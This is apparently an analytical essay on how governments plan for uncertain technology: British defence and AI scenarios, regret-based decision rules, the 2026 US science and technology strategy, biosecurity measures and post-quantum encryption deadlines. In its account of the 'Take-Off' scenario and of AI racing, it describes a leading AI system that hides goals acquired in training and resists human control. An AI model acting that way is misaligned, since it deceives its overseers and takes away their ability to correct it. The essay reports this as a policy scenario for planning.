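The team never claims to have calculated probabilities, and in principle its first class is based only on recurrence across worlds. But it describes good bets as "reliable" and tells planners to address probable bets because of "their likelihood and significance". It defines the third class by low likelihood and gives no count of worlds. The scheme has no obvious place for a feature that appears in only one world if that world is fairly plausible.

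Some of the recurrence also comes from the scenarios' assumptions. Growing dependence on AI was among the trends behind all five worlds, so AI could be expected to appear in the military decisions of each. None of the worlds has engineers failing to build a large quantum computer, so the recurrence of broken encryption is weak evidence that they will succeed. Recurrence would be better evidence if a feature still appeared when the technology itself developed differently from world to world.

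The team also seems to have weighted the worlds without saying so. One good bet is that rivalry among major powers and the growing influence of others "will likely destabilise the international order". That is supposed to hold in all five worlds, including one defined by the survival of the present order. An order can be shaken and survive, so the two can be reconciled, but it takes some effort. Respect for international law and norms for new technology fall in the low-probability class, although a global agreement on technology is one of the expected signs of the first pathway. The simplest explanation is that the team thought the cooperative world unlikely. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about probability, and stating it would have helped readers.

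The exercise still has some value. The team consulted defence officials and researchers from at least nine other countries, so its assumptions do not come from one office alone. But most of the people it names work on defence and are likely to share many assumptions. Scenarios built by an outside group on different axes, such as the speed of AI progress and the number of states that control it, would be a stronger check than more consultation on the same five worlds.

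### The superintelligence entry

The entry on superintelligence is the hardest to interpret. In the body of the paper, the ministry's team writes that a further evolution from AGI to superintelligence is "feasible by 2040", while in the list of bets they class superintelligence replacing AGI as a low-probability event. These statements are compatible, because a feasible event can still be unlikely. The larger difficulty is that superintelligence can only replace AGI if AGI already exists, and the team doesn't define AGI, give a date for it, or list its arrival as a bet of any class.

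The entry combines several events, so its probability is a product:

$$P(\text{entry}) = P(\text{AGI}) \times P(\text{superintelligence} \mid \text{AGI}) \times P(\text{uneven adoption} \mid \text{superintelligence})$$

The last factor is probably close to one, because powerful technology seldom reaches everyone at once. The first two could take very different values. One planner might give AGI a 90% chance by 2040 and superintelligence a 10% chance of following in time. Another might give AGI only a 10% chance, but superintelligence a 90% chance of following if AGI arrives. Both get about 9% and would agree with the ministry's rating. Yet the first planner should be redesigning the armed forces around AGI now, while the second should mainly worry about how little warning there would be.

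If the ministry's team agrees with the first planner, its good bets leave out the most important technological development of the next 15 years. If it agrees with the second, the phrase "replaces artificial general intelligence" is misleading. Or perhaps nobody on the team worked through the question, and the wording reflects a familiar sequence in which AGI comes before superintelligence.

Other forecasters have been more specific. SCSP's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives probabilities for its statements about 2035. Where it can, it takes them from websites that pool many people's forecasts. In late 2024, the pooled forecasts put a weak form of AGI in 2027 and an AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks 21 months later, before the end of 2029. The latter would count as superintelligence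 on many definitions. The study also includes high-impact events with a 35–50% chance of happening, so that planners can prepare for them.

The pooled forecasts are hard to reconcile with a low probability for 2040, a decade later, though they may be wrong, and people who enjoy forecasting AI may be unusually impressed by it. RAND Europe (2025) says AGI has moved from speculation to the centre of strategic debate. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The ministry's lower estimate looks too low on the evidence available by March 2026, though the ministry may have good reasons that it doesn't give.

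### Five AI futures for 2030

Another part of the British government, the Government Office for Science, has written scenarios in which AI is the main uncertainty. The office, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, published *AI Scenarios 2030* on 15 June 2026. The AI Security Institute and the technology department helped produce it. The office had developed a first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

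For the first set, the office identified five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, producing 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that made no sense, for example because one outcome ruled out another, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts took part in the whole exercise.

The 2026 edition scores each of six uncertainties from 1 to 5. Capability is how good AI becomes. Distribution is how widely companies, countries and the public share access to the best systems. Security covers whether AI stays under control and how badly people misuse it. The others are how far people adopt AI, how many workers it displaces, and how well countries cooperate.

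| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough judgements (an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, where the main text has a 3), but they still show how much the five futures differ. In Open Frontier, progress slows, but many companies and countries have systems close to the best, which helps competition but also helps criminals. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work and unemployment is stable, while in Transformation Economy, AI replaces so many office workers that unemployment reaches recession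 levels.

Take-Off is the most alarming scenario. From 2029, the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An arms race between the United States and China leads both to neglect safety. The leading system, which by then runs critical systems, hides goals it picked up in training, including resisting human control. The Ministry of Defence took part in the scenario workshops, yet its own paper, published three months earlier, treats superintelligence as improbable even by 2040. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely any scenario is, so the two documents don't formally contradict each other, but an official who read both would still struggle to decide how much to spend on preparing for such a system.

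The office is clearer than the ministry about what it means for a theme to recur across scenarios. It warns that themes found in most or all of them "should not be interpreted as predictions". This warning is right because the five futures were chosen partly for their diversity, so appearing in four of them does not mean a theme has an 80% chance of coming true. Yet the first theme the office lists is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". This theme was bound to recur, because even the lowest capability level the office considered was substantially above that of 2026 systems. Another theme is that a few companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI, although the Open Frontier scenario describes roughly the opposite.

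In the 2023 set, the scenario most pessimistic about progress was called "AI Disappoints". The office replaced it with Slow Burn because it now thinks that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. This is a reasonable forecast. The office's evidence includes a measurement by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office rewrote all five scenarios in response. A set written in 2023 and published in 2025 was already behind events, so updating scenarios quickly may matter as much as writing them well.

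### How scenarios affect judgement

Officials use the scenarios in three main ways, according to the Government Office for Science. In stress testing, they test a policy against each future and note where it fails. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. They can also introduce a shock, such as the failure of a trusted safety check, and see how it affects the plan.

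When health department officials adapted the scenarios for health and social care, they kept only the three with high AI capability. They treated advanced AI as a given and asked how the health service would deploy and govern it. This makes sense for a stress test, because those futures put the most strain on the system, but people may later forget that the other scenarios were left out. If a hospital trust trained fewer radiologists because of such a test, it would be poorly prepared for Slow Burn, where public opposition and legal worries keep AI out of some medical uses.

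Experiments point to another problem, which is that a good story can seem more likely than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters and planners, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. An invasion and a break together cannot be likelier than a break alone, but the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high. Both estimates were below 1%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

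Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who had found political experts overconfident, also asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for countries they studied. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to well over 100%. The exercise had led them to take more possibilities seriously, but they had not lowered their estimates for the old ones to compensate.

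These experiments tested probability estimates, and neither measured whether people then made better plans. But they do suggest a simple precaution. After a scenario exercise, planners could write down a probability for each future, including "none of these", and check that the total is 100%. The British authors avoid numbers so that readers won't treat scenarios as forecasts, but readers will probably form estimates anyway, and unwritten estimates are harder to correct.

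### From a published paper to a decision

All the British papers carry a disclaimer that they are not policy. The 2040 paper "does not represent official policy or strategy" of the government or the ministry, and the Government Office for Science makes a similar statement. The previous edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2018) carried the same disclaimer but added that the findings represented the view of the ministry's own futures centre. The 2024 edition drops that sentence, so the findings no longer formally represent even the centre's view.

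Because the scenarios, like other companion documents, are separate from the strategy itself, officials are free to describe a Russian victory in Ukraine or the decline of the United States, but nobody has to act on what they write.

The work does reach the people who write strategy. *GST 7*, published in 2024, says its emerging findings contributed to the government's 2023 update of its foreign and defence policy. According to the official web page for the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, the study would also be an important body of evidence for the Strategic Defence Review. The ministry planned follow-up papers on what the trends imply, some of them classified, so part of the influence is not public. However, "contributed to" and "evidence for" are weak claims. They would be true even if only one paragraph had reached a minister's briefing, and they don't identify any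 decision that the study changed.

The order of publication also limited what the 2040 paper could do. The Strategic Defence Review appeared in June 2025, and the 2040 paper, which quotes the review in its foreword, followed nine months later. The public version of the military implications thus came after the main decisions, although the general study of world order came before them. The 2040 paper is intended for the next stage, to inform the design of forces and test the assumptions behind that design.

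Their advice on unlikely events would be the easiest to turn into a decision. For superintelligence, officials must either develop a contingency plan or "consciously accept the risk" of not having one. Someone with the authority to accept that risk would have to do so, preferably in writing. The advice doesn't specify who must choose between the two options or by when.

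## Hedges: actions that limit the loss if a technology surprises

A contingency plan for superintelligence would be a hedge. It would cost a little now and help only if the Ministry of Defence were wrong in its main expectation, that such a system is unlikely by 2040. A government that puts most of its research budget into AI weapons because it expects AI to decide future wars is instead making a bet, since it does well if it is right and badly if it is wrong.

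Many measures that limit the loss from a surprise are also useful when no surprise comes. A vaccine factory, for example, can earn money in ordinary years and save lives in a pandemic. It is therefore more useful to ask how a measure would perform in futures the government does not expect than whether the government calls it a hedge.

### Regret, with invented numbers

Decision theorists answer that question with regret, the gap between the result a government gets and the best result it could have had in the same future. If V(a, f) is the value of the result when the government takes action a and future f comes about, the regret is

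$$R(a,f) = \max_{b} V(b,f) - V(a,f)$$

where b stands for each of the available actions in turn. The best action for a given future has no regret in that future. When the figures are losses, the same sum becomes the loss from the chosen action minus the smallest loss available.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951, turns this into a rule for choosing without probabilities. The planner works out the regret of each action in every future, then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) reports that planners have proposed the rule for flood defences and waste management. It appeals to public bodies partly because a fixed procedure protects them from suspicions of favouritism.

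The next table shows invented losses for a government facing transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and warfare about as much as industrialisation did. This AI may come early or late, and the government can try to lead in the technology, build resilience (backups, defences and emergency capacity), or wait.

| Action | Loss if early | Loss if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
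|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 40 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Resilience | 25 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Waiting | 90 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 65 |

An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest possible loss, which is 25 if the technology comes early and 0 if it comes late. Resilience has the smallest maximum regret, at 12.

If a leading country could contain much of the harm from a breakthrough, so that leadership lost only 20 in the early case, the largest regrets would be 10 for leadership, 12 for resilience and 70 for waiting. Leadership would then be the best choice by this measure, as it would be for any early loss below 37.

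The dates matter much less in this example. With the original losses, resilience also has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of early arrival above about 16%. An official who thinks the chance is 20% and a colleague who thinks it is 90% could therefore both choose resilience while still disagreeing about timing. With the lower loss for leadership, both would switch to leadership. To choose between the two options together, they need to agree on whether leading reduces the harm of a breakthrough.

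A government can also combine actions. If the effects scale with spending, an even split between leadership and resilience has a largest regret of 11 on the original figures, lower than that of either action alone.

*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) explains why comparing only worst losses can mislead. If a disaster in one further future would cause a loss of about 500 whatever the government did, a planner using this rule would choose whichever action saved a point or two in the disaster, even if it lost 50 points in every other future. Comparing regrets prevents this by subtracting the part of the loss that nobody could have avoided. In a small trial with random costs, Anderson and Zachary found that minimax regret gave an average cost only about 4% lower than the worst-loss rule.

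Under this rule, removing an option that nobody would choose can change which of the remaining options wins. Suppose leadership's early loss in the invented figures is 30. The largest regrets are then 10 for leadership and 12 for resilience, so leadership wins. If waiting is removed, the smallest loss in the late case rises from 0 to 10. The largest regrets fall to 5 for leadership and 2 for resilience, so resilience wins. An official who favours leadership therefore has a reason to keep waiting on the list, even though nobody would choose it. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could game the rule in this way.

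They also prove that if planners have to set n quantities, each of which can take any value in a range, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A ministry could study 50 scenarios to choose a single budget figure and find that only two of them determined it. Planners who adopt the rule to avoid making up probabilities may end up choosing extreme scenarios just as arbitrarily.

### Robust decision making, step by step

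Lempert and colleagues try to avoid this dependence by testing plans against a very large number of futures. Their method, robust decision making, usually goes through five steps:

1. Officials and other interested parties list their aims, their options, what they do not know, and how they think each option leads to results.
2. Analysts run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures in a computer model.
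3. They search the results for what the failures have in common, for example that a plan fails whenever a rival copies the technology within a year.
4. Officials compare what each option gives up, and in which futures.
5. They redesign the options to deal with the failures, often by adding a later action that depends on events, and run the tests again.

Analysts often prefer the option whose regret stays below a chosen limit in the largest share of futures, so that one extreme case does not determine the choice. In an early application to climate policy, RAND researchers generated 1,611 futures from a model with 30 uncertain inputs. They compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. The combination did well on this test and on minimax regret.

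Analysts can treat disagreement about the model itself in a similar way. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derives candidate policies from 100 model structures in the literature and ranks each policy by its largest regret. Accounting for this disagreement favoured faster emissions cuts.

Security planners have no comparable set of models for AI. Nobody has a tested account of how a six-month lead in AI affects safety, so computer analysis would mostly reproduce its users' assumptions. The third step is still worth doing on paper, because a government that wrote "this plan fails if the leading model is stolen" would understand its strategy better than one that described only its goals.

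### The August 2026 strategy: hedges and bets under one name

The Trump administration's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (White House, 2026), published on 18 August 2026, uses the vocabulary of hedging for AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. Congress requires the document, which is a companion to the 2025 security strategy. According to *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026), it is the first with that title since the Clinton administration's in 1995.

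In December 2025, the White House declared that quantum computing would help decide the future of military power. Eight months later, it issued an appendix that is much more candid about technology than the document it accompanies. The White House now acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about what some fast-moving technologies will mean for security, and when. The appendix puts quantum technology's contributions on the battlefield and in homeland defence in brackets, which mark technologies whose specific implications "have yet to emerge".

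The White House describes technological resilience as "a form of hedging" against technologies that might upset strategic stability or give someone an advantage. It gives three examples, all with uncertain effects and timing. AGI could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats", biotechnology could produce engineered weapons or enhance human performance, and quantum breakthroughs could change sensing, communications, computing and information security.

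The proposed response combines leadership in these technologies, redundancy, continuing assessment and, in some areas, mutual restraint. They are not all hedges.

| Measure | If a breakthrough comes early | If it comes late or never | Hedge or bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Helps if the lead buys time to prepare; harms if the race spreads the danger | Some research money wasted | Mostly a bet |
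| Redundancy | Limits the damage | Cost of spare capacity | Hedge |
| Continuing assessment | Gives warning, if somebody acts on it | Small cost | Cheap hedge, but only with power to act |
| Mutual restraint | Removes a threat if rivals comply | Saves money | Hedge if cheating is visible; otherwise a bet on rivals' honesty |

Redundancy is the simplest of the four hedges. The White House distinguishes three kinds: copies of a system in different places, reserves held for use after an attack, and duplicate systems that do not share the same weakness. Its example is the American nuclear force, which an enemy could disable only by finding submarines, destroying dispersed missiles and catching bombers at the same time. The stated goal is "graceful degradation", in which a damaged system gets worse gradually instead of failing all at once.

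Applied to AI, redundancy would mean that a power company using AI to control the grid also kept trained staff and conventional software that could run the grid instead. A second AI system from the same developer would be a poor backup because it might share the first system's fault. Redundancy offers limited protection against AGI, because it works by making an attacker solve several hard technical problems at once, and a sufficiently capable AI might be able to do that.

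Assessment is cheap by comparison, and the White House wants it to guide where the country competes and where it seeks restraint. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would set up a Pentagon cell to follow the progress of China and other adversaries towards AGI. That would be useful, but the cell could miss the first surprise, which could easily be domestic because many of the most advanced systems come from American companies. Assessment also changes nothing unless someone must act when a signpost occurs, meaning an event named in advance as a sign that a plan is failing.

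The White House cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space as precedents for mutual restraint. It proposes no such agreement for AI or quantum technology but leaves room for one. The biological ban shows how restraint can become a bet that others will comply. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. More recently, Britain and four European partners concluded that Russia had breached the same treaty by poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a lethal toxin. The White House sensibly pairs restraint with "persistent readiness" to respond if others cheat, and that readiness provides the hedge.

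The strategy does not divide money among the four measures. It refers agencies to a separate budget memorandum and to technology plans still to come. Readers would need the figures for each measure to tell whether the administration was mainly hedging or mainly betting, since spending on leadership and spending on backups can both appear under "resilience".

### Whether leading prevents surprise or causes it

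The White House argues that leadership counts as resilience because it works by "reducing the risk that a breakthrough catches the United States by surprise". This argument has considerable merit, because people who build the most advanced systems usually learn first what those systems can do, and they have the longest time to prepare a defence.

Mahmood (2026) makes a related argument for AI dominance in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that recent systems have found thousands of flaws in supposedly secure software, so companies now keep their best models from the public. If those companies are American, officials in Washington can warn banks and power companies before a rival has an equally good system. A country two years behind might first learn of such a capability when someone used it in an attack.

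The opposing argument is that racing creates much of the danger. Companies and governments in a close race have less time to test what they build, and each announcement gives their rivals a reason to hurry. In the British scenario Take-Off, described earlier, this kind of race leads to a system that resists human control. The country that builds such a system first is also likely to be the first one harmed by it.

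A country that develops a technology first can also lose its lead to spies. American scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and by building it first the United States made sure that Germany could not surprise it. But Soviet spies obtained the design, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. A modern AI model may be easier to steal because, once trained, it is a set of computer files.

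The two arguments are about partly different dangers. Leading protects well against a hostile state getting a decisive weapon first. It helps less against criminals who obtain a copy of the leader's own system, and it helps against a loss of control only if the leader is willing to slow down. Leadership would then count as a hedge to the extent that the leader uses the extra time for testing and defence rather than for extending the lead.

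The White House strategy lists "interpretability and control" and the security of AI systems among the research fields that agencies should support, and work in these fields would reduce the harm from a breakthrough in any country. But the White House also rules out halting technological progress, calls for less regulation, and asks agencies to reverse overly cautious research cultures. It does not explain what it would do with a lead, or what evidence would persuade it to give up part of it.

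The US lead in AI may be narrow. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* points out that the White House asks for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space but only for "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomy. If that wording is deliberate, the administration expects rivals to stay close, which would leave little time to spare.

Practitioners seem to worry most about adversaries misusing AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 72% of respondents put this among their top three concerns. The median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040. The respondents included former senior officials and retired admirals and generals. They know adversaries well, but people who have spent their careers on hostile states may underrate dangers that don't come from an adversary.

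Leadership in AI is therefore mainly a bet. It is a real hedge against a rival's breakthrough, but much less of one against a country's own. In the invented example, the early loss from leadership would be well below 37 for a country that used its lead to prepare, and could be far above 40 for one that did not. The White House combines leadership and resilience in a single phrase, "resilience by leading", so it never has to compare the two in its strategy.

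### Biotechnology: the race and the safety net

American policy on biotechnology also contains a large bet. Congress set up the independent National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to study the field, and the commission's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) includes a section headed "The United States Must Win the Biotechnology Race". The National Law Review quotes the aim as outrunning Beijing and slowing it down. The commission warned that without urgent action the country would lose its leading position within three years. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) points out that the commissioners finished their work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and cut staff at the health agencies, so the warning did not account for those cuts.

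Leading in biotechnology is probably a better hedge than leading in AI. The laboratories and factories that produce new medicines can also produce a vaccine against an agent that nobody predicted. But the same research spreads dangerous skills, and a country can buy much of the protection without leading in biotechnology.

Three kinds of protection matter most. Disease surveillance detects an outbreak early. Medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs and tests, limit how many people it harms. In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check each order and customer for signs of danger, which makes it harder to obtain the material for a weapon.

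Surveillance and countermeasures work even when no one knows who or what caused an outbreak. In its first days, an outbreak that began with an infected animal may look the same to hospital staff as one that began with a laboratory leak or a terrorist attack. The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) covers natural, accidental and deliberate incidents, as does the British approach described in the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026). This breadth makes a strategy robust, because officials who disagree completely about the most likely attacker can still agree to buy a better detector.

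These measures also have everyday uses that offset part of their price even if no attack comes. A hospital, for example, can use a fast test on its ordinary patients every winter. In the terms of the worked example, the regret in the late case is therefore small, which is a large advantage for any hedge whose funding must be approved every year.

### What Britain has built

Britain adopted a biological security strategy in 2023, aiming to be resilient to "a spectrum of biological threats" by 2030. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the latest progress report, covers July 2025 to July 2026. It gives more detail on delivery than most security documents, including some commitments that the government has only partly met.

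The most promising work on surveillance uses metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. It might find a new or engineered microbe that an ordinary test would miss, because an ordinary test looks only for one suspected microbe. By July 2026, 18 hospital sites were setting up the service for severe respiratory illness. The plan was for up to 30, and the government now hopes to reach 30 within another year. Diagnosis took seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests.

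Eight large hospital sites also send data to a national platform. Over the winter it received about 900 samples and detected microbes suspected of causing disease in more than 90% of them. This is encouraging, but the patients were already ill, mostly with familiar infections, so the result does not show how soon the system would detect a new one. A network that samples severely ill patients will also tend to find an outbreak after it has begun to spread.

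Sewage can give an earlier and less selective signal. The UK Health Security Agency built a system to collect and analyse wastewater at 31 sites, but the targeted tests cover 12 priority pathogens and could miss an agent outside that list. The government says it wants to put new effort into methods that do not depend on a list, and it plans further trials of wastewater and air sampling.

A tool called the Biothreats Radar combines the information for 14 departments and agencies. Officials used it in 2026 after an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection usually carried by rodents, on a cruise ship in the South Atlantic. The response included a mobile laboratory on Saint Helena and a parachute drop of medical staff and supplies onto Tristan da Cunha. The outbreak tested coordination in practice, but it involved a known virus and a small number of people.

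Moderna opened a centre in Oxfordshire in September 2025 that can make mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. The British government supports an international goal of having vaccines, treatments and tests within 100 days of a new threat. It has also set up a laboratory that should be able to process 13,000 samples in eight hours once fully working, or about 39,000 a day if it runs round the clock. Britain had capacity for several hundred thousand a day at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the new laboratory is a starting point for expansion and could not meet pandemic demand alone.

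Construction is a bigger problem than money for the national biosecurity centres, because laboratories that open in the 2030s cannot help in an outbreak before then. Ministers have announced more than £1.83 billion for the network, but in July 2026 the main laboratory at Weybridge, which deals with animal disease, was still in the final stages of design, and the public health campus at Harlow was waiting for final approval of its business case.

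### DNA screening, and the trouble with gaps

Screening mainly stops individuals and small groups, who need to buy what they cannot make, and it works against them whatever their motive. It does nothing about natural outbreaks, and a state with its own equipment can avoid it.

Gaps weaken DNA order screening more than they weaken disease surveillance. Surveillance that covers half the country still gives something like half the protection. If companies with 95% of the DNA market screen their orders, they will probably catch a careless buyer, but a determined one will go to the other 5%. Voluntary rules are therefore a weak form of this hedge, however many reputable firms follow them.

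Britain's rules were still voluntary in July 2026. The government had surveyed companies and users about its guidance and planned to decide over the next year whether to make it legally binding. US standards were also voluntary as of February 2025, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*. The commission found that the US government had taken 13 years to update its screening guidance, and that the resulting framework applied only to federal research. The industry wanted a standard the government could enforce.

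The lists used for the checks also go out of date. A company can easily compare an order with the genome of a known virus, but not with an organism that nobody has catalogued. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will be inadequate once new organisms become fairly easy to design. AI tools make that more likely, but they could also help screeners judge what an unfamiliar sequence might do.

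The American commission proposed a single new body, probably in the Commerce Department, to enforce screening, test existing safeguards for weaknesses, fund better ones and license high-containment laboratories. It also found that the government does not routinely evaluate its present tools, so it does not know how much safety they provide or how much research they prevent. This finding is less prominent than others but may be the most important. Without that information, nobody can estimate the losses in a table like the invented one above.

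### Judging a hedge before the disaster

Opinions of Britain's progress are mostly favourable. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* concludes that delivery has mostly matched ambition, and Mauroni, in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, calls the strategy well executed. The government says it has delivered all its short-term commitments, but the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* found the first year slower than expected.

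Most of those commitments are for things the government can complete on its own, such as publishing a plan, opening a centre or holding a meeting. Meeting them shows that officials did the work, but not that the country would now detect a new disease a week sooner. A target for that kind of improvement would be harder to meet and much more informative.

Hedges are also easy to neglect because the money spent on them seems wasted in a quiet year. American officials and commentators have worried about cuts to the White House staff who deal with biological threats. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* expresses some of the same concern but cautions that a reorganisation is not in itself evidence of weaker preparation, since the administration moved pandemic work into the National Security Council. Changes in staff structure are poor evidence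 of either weaker or stronger preparation.

A realistic exercise is better evidence. In Exercise Pegasus, thousands of people, from ambulance crews to ministers, responded to an invented virus from a fictional island. The designers kept most details secret so that participants could not prepare their answers. The government promised to publish the findings in winter 2026.

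## Quantum computing: a hedge with dates attached

Governments had spent several years replacing the encryption that a quantum computer could break, although they did not know when anyone would build one. In December 2026, two AI companies reported flaws in some of the old encryption, which was an unplanned test of this hedge.

Most of that encryption is public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no prior contact establish a secret key over a public channel. Its main forms are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a related problem. Shor's method would solve both problems on a large enough quantum computer.

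A spy agency can copy encrypted messages now and store them until that computer arrives to read them, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) calls it a leading concern for security agencies. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, wrote in an advisory that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026).

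Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, are less vulnerable than encrypted data to being stored now and attacked later, because few people would gain by forging a 2026 signature in 2040. But once a quantum computer can forge signatures, its owner could disguise malicious software as a genuine update.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the timing problem to a short sum. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years the migration to new encryption will take, and z the years until someone has a capable machine. Some secrets are in danger if

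$$x + y > z$$

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years (x), migrating to new encryption takes 8 years (y), and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years (z). Data encrypted in year 1 must stay secret until year 11, so it is safe. Data encrypted in year 3 must stay secret until year 13, a year after the machine arrives. The organisation uses the old encryption until year 8, so everything it sends from year 2 to year 8 is exposed. That is six years of traffic, or x + y − z. Nothing the organisation does in year 9 can protect this traffic, because someone else already has copies. To avoid any exposure, it would have had to finish migrating in two years.

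The organisation can shorten y, but it has little influence over x and almost none over z. It can also choose which systems to move first. A card payment may need only a few days of secrecy, so it can wait. An informant's identity may need fifty years, and if the machine is twelve years away, any such record that an adversary intercepts today is already compromised. This is the main reason to migrate in stages, beginning with the secrets that must be kept longest.

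### The deadlines and their revisions

| Systems | Deadlines | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 | In December 2026 the NSA urged operators to go faster |
| Other US federal systems | Complete the move by 2030 | A June 2026 executive order brought the date forward from 2035 |
| UK organisations | Plan by 2028, move the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 and everything by 2035 | None; officials reaffirmed the dates in December 2026 |
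| EU member states | Start by the end of 2026, move high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035 | These are the dates in the EU roadmap of June 2025 |

The American dates come from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The 2030 deadline may not apply uniformly, since *Quantum Threat to Encryption is Now a Federal Procurement Issue* (2026), a press release from the vendor Qtonic Quantum, refers to dates in both 2030 and 2031 for the more important federal systems. Three days after the order, the White House budget office told agencies to migrate in phases and submit their plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*).

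On the same day, President Trump signed a second order directing a national effort to build a useful quantum computer, according to Kelley (2026), in *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*. The administration was therefore trying to shorten both z and y. The two aims are consistent if an American machine arrives first and its design stays secret, but the migration has to succeed in case neither happens.

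Britain's dates are guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, which set out the stages in *PQC migration roadmap unveiled*. *NCSC proposes its PQC transition timeline to UK Policy makers*, a podcast with the timeline's lead author, Jeremy Bradley, discusses how government and industry can cooperate without formal mandates. In December 2026 the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said of the deadlines, "These aren't optional" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A company that misses a date in guidance may face no penalty, so he was probably relying on persuasion.

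Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. This is impressive progress, and it required nothing of most users because their browsers and phones updated automatically. But the share of traffic protected is a poor guide to the share of systems protected. Video and shopping sites account for a lot of traffic, while a power station's controls or a military radio account for very little and are much harder to replace. Legislators would learn more from the share of government systems that have switched to post-quantum encryption.

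### Dates for action without a date for the threat

None of these governments had to determine when a quantum computer would arrive. The NCSC argued in a 2024 presentation that the timetable should depend on when well-implemented post-quantum software is available, and that organisations should plan the change as part of normal upgrades. It also warned that a rushed migration leads to poor security. Badly installed encryption can create a flaw that even an unskilled attacker could exploit, years before any quantum computer exists. Germany's cyber agency instead assumed, for its most sensitive systems, that a capable machine would exist in the early 2030s. It described this as a benchmark for assessing risk rather than a forecast.

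Experts still disagree widely about the date. For a report published in December 2024 by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 of them when a quantum computer would be able to break a standard RSA key within 24 hours. The average chance they gave of this happening within ten years was 19% or 34%, depending on whether one uses the low or high end of the ranges they chose. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that errors will prevent large quantum computers from ever working. Google has set itself a 2029 deadline for its own migration, though a company can choose an early deadline without expecting the machine that year.

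The survey is two years old, and the estimates have probably moved closer since. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking such a key would take about 20 million quantum bits. In May 2025, while engineers were still building small machines, Gidney cut this figure by a factor of about 20, to below one million, mainly by improving the method.

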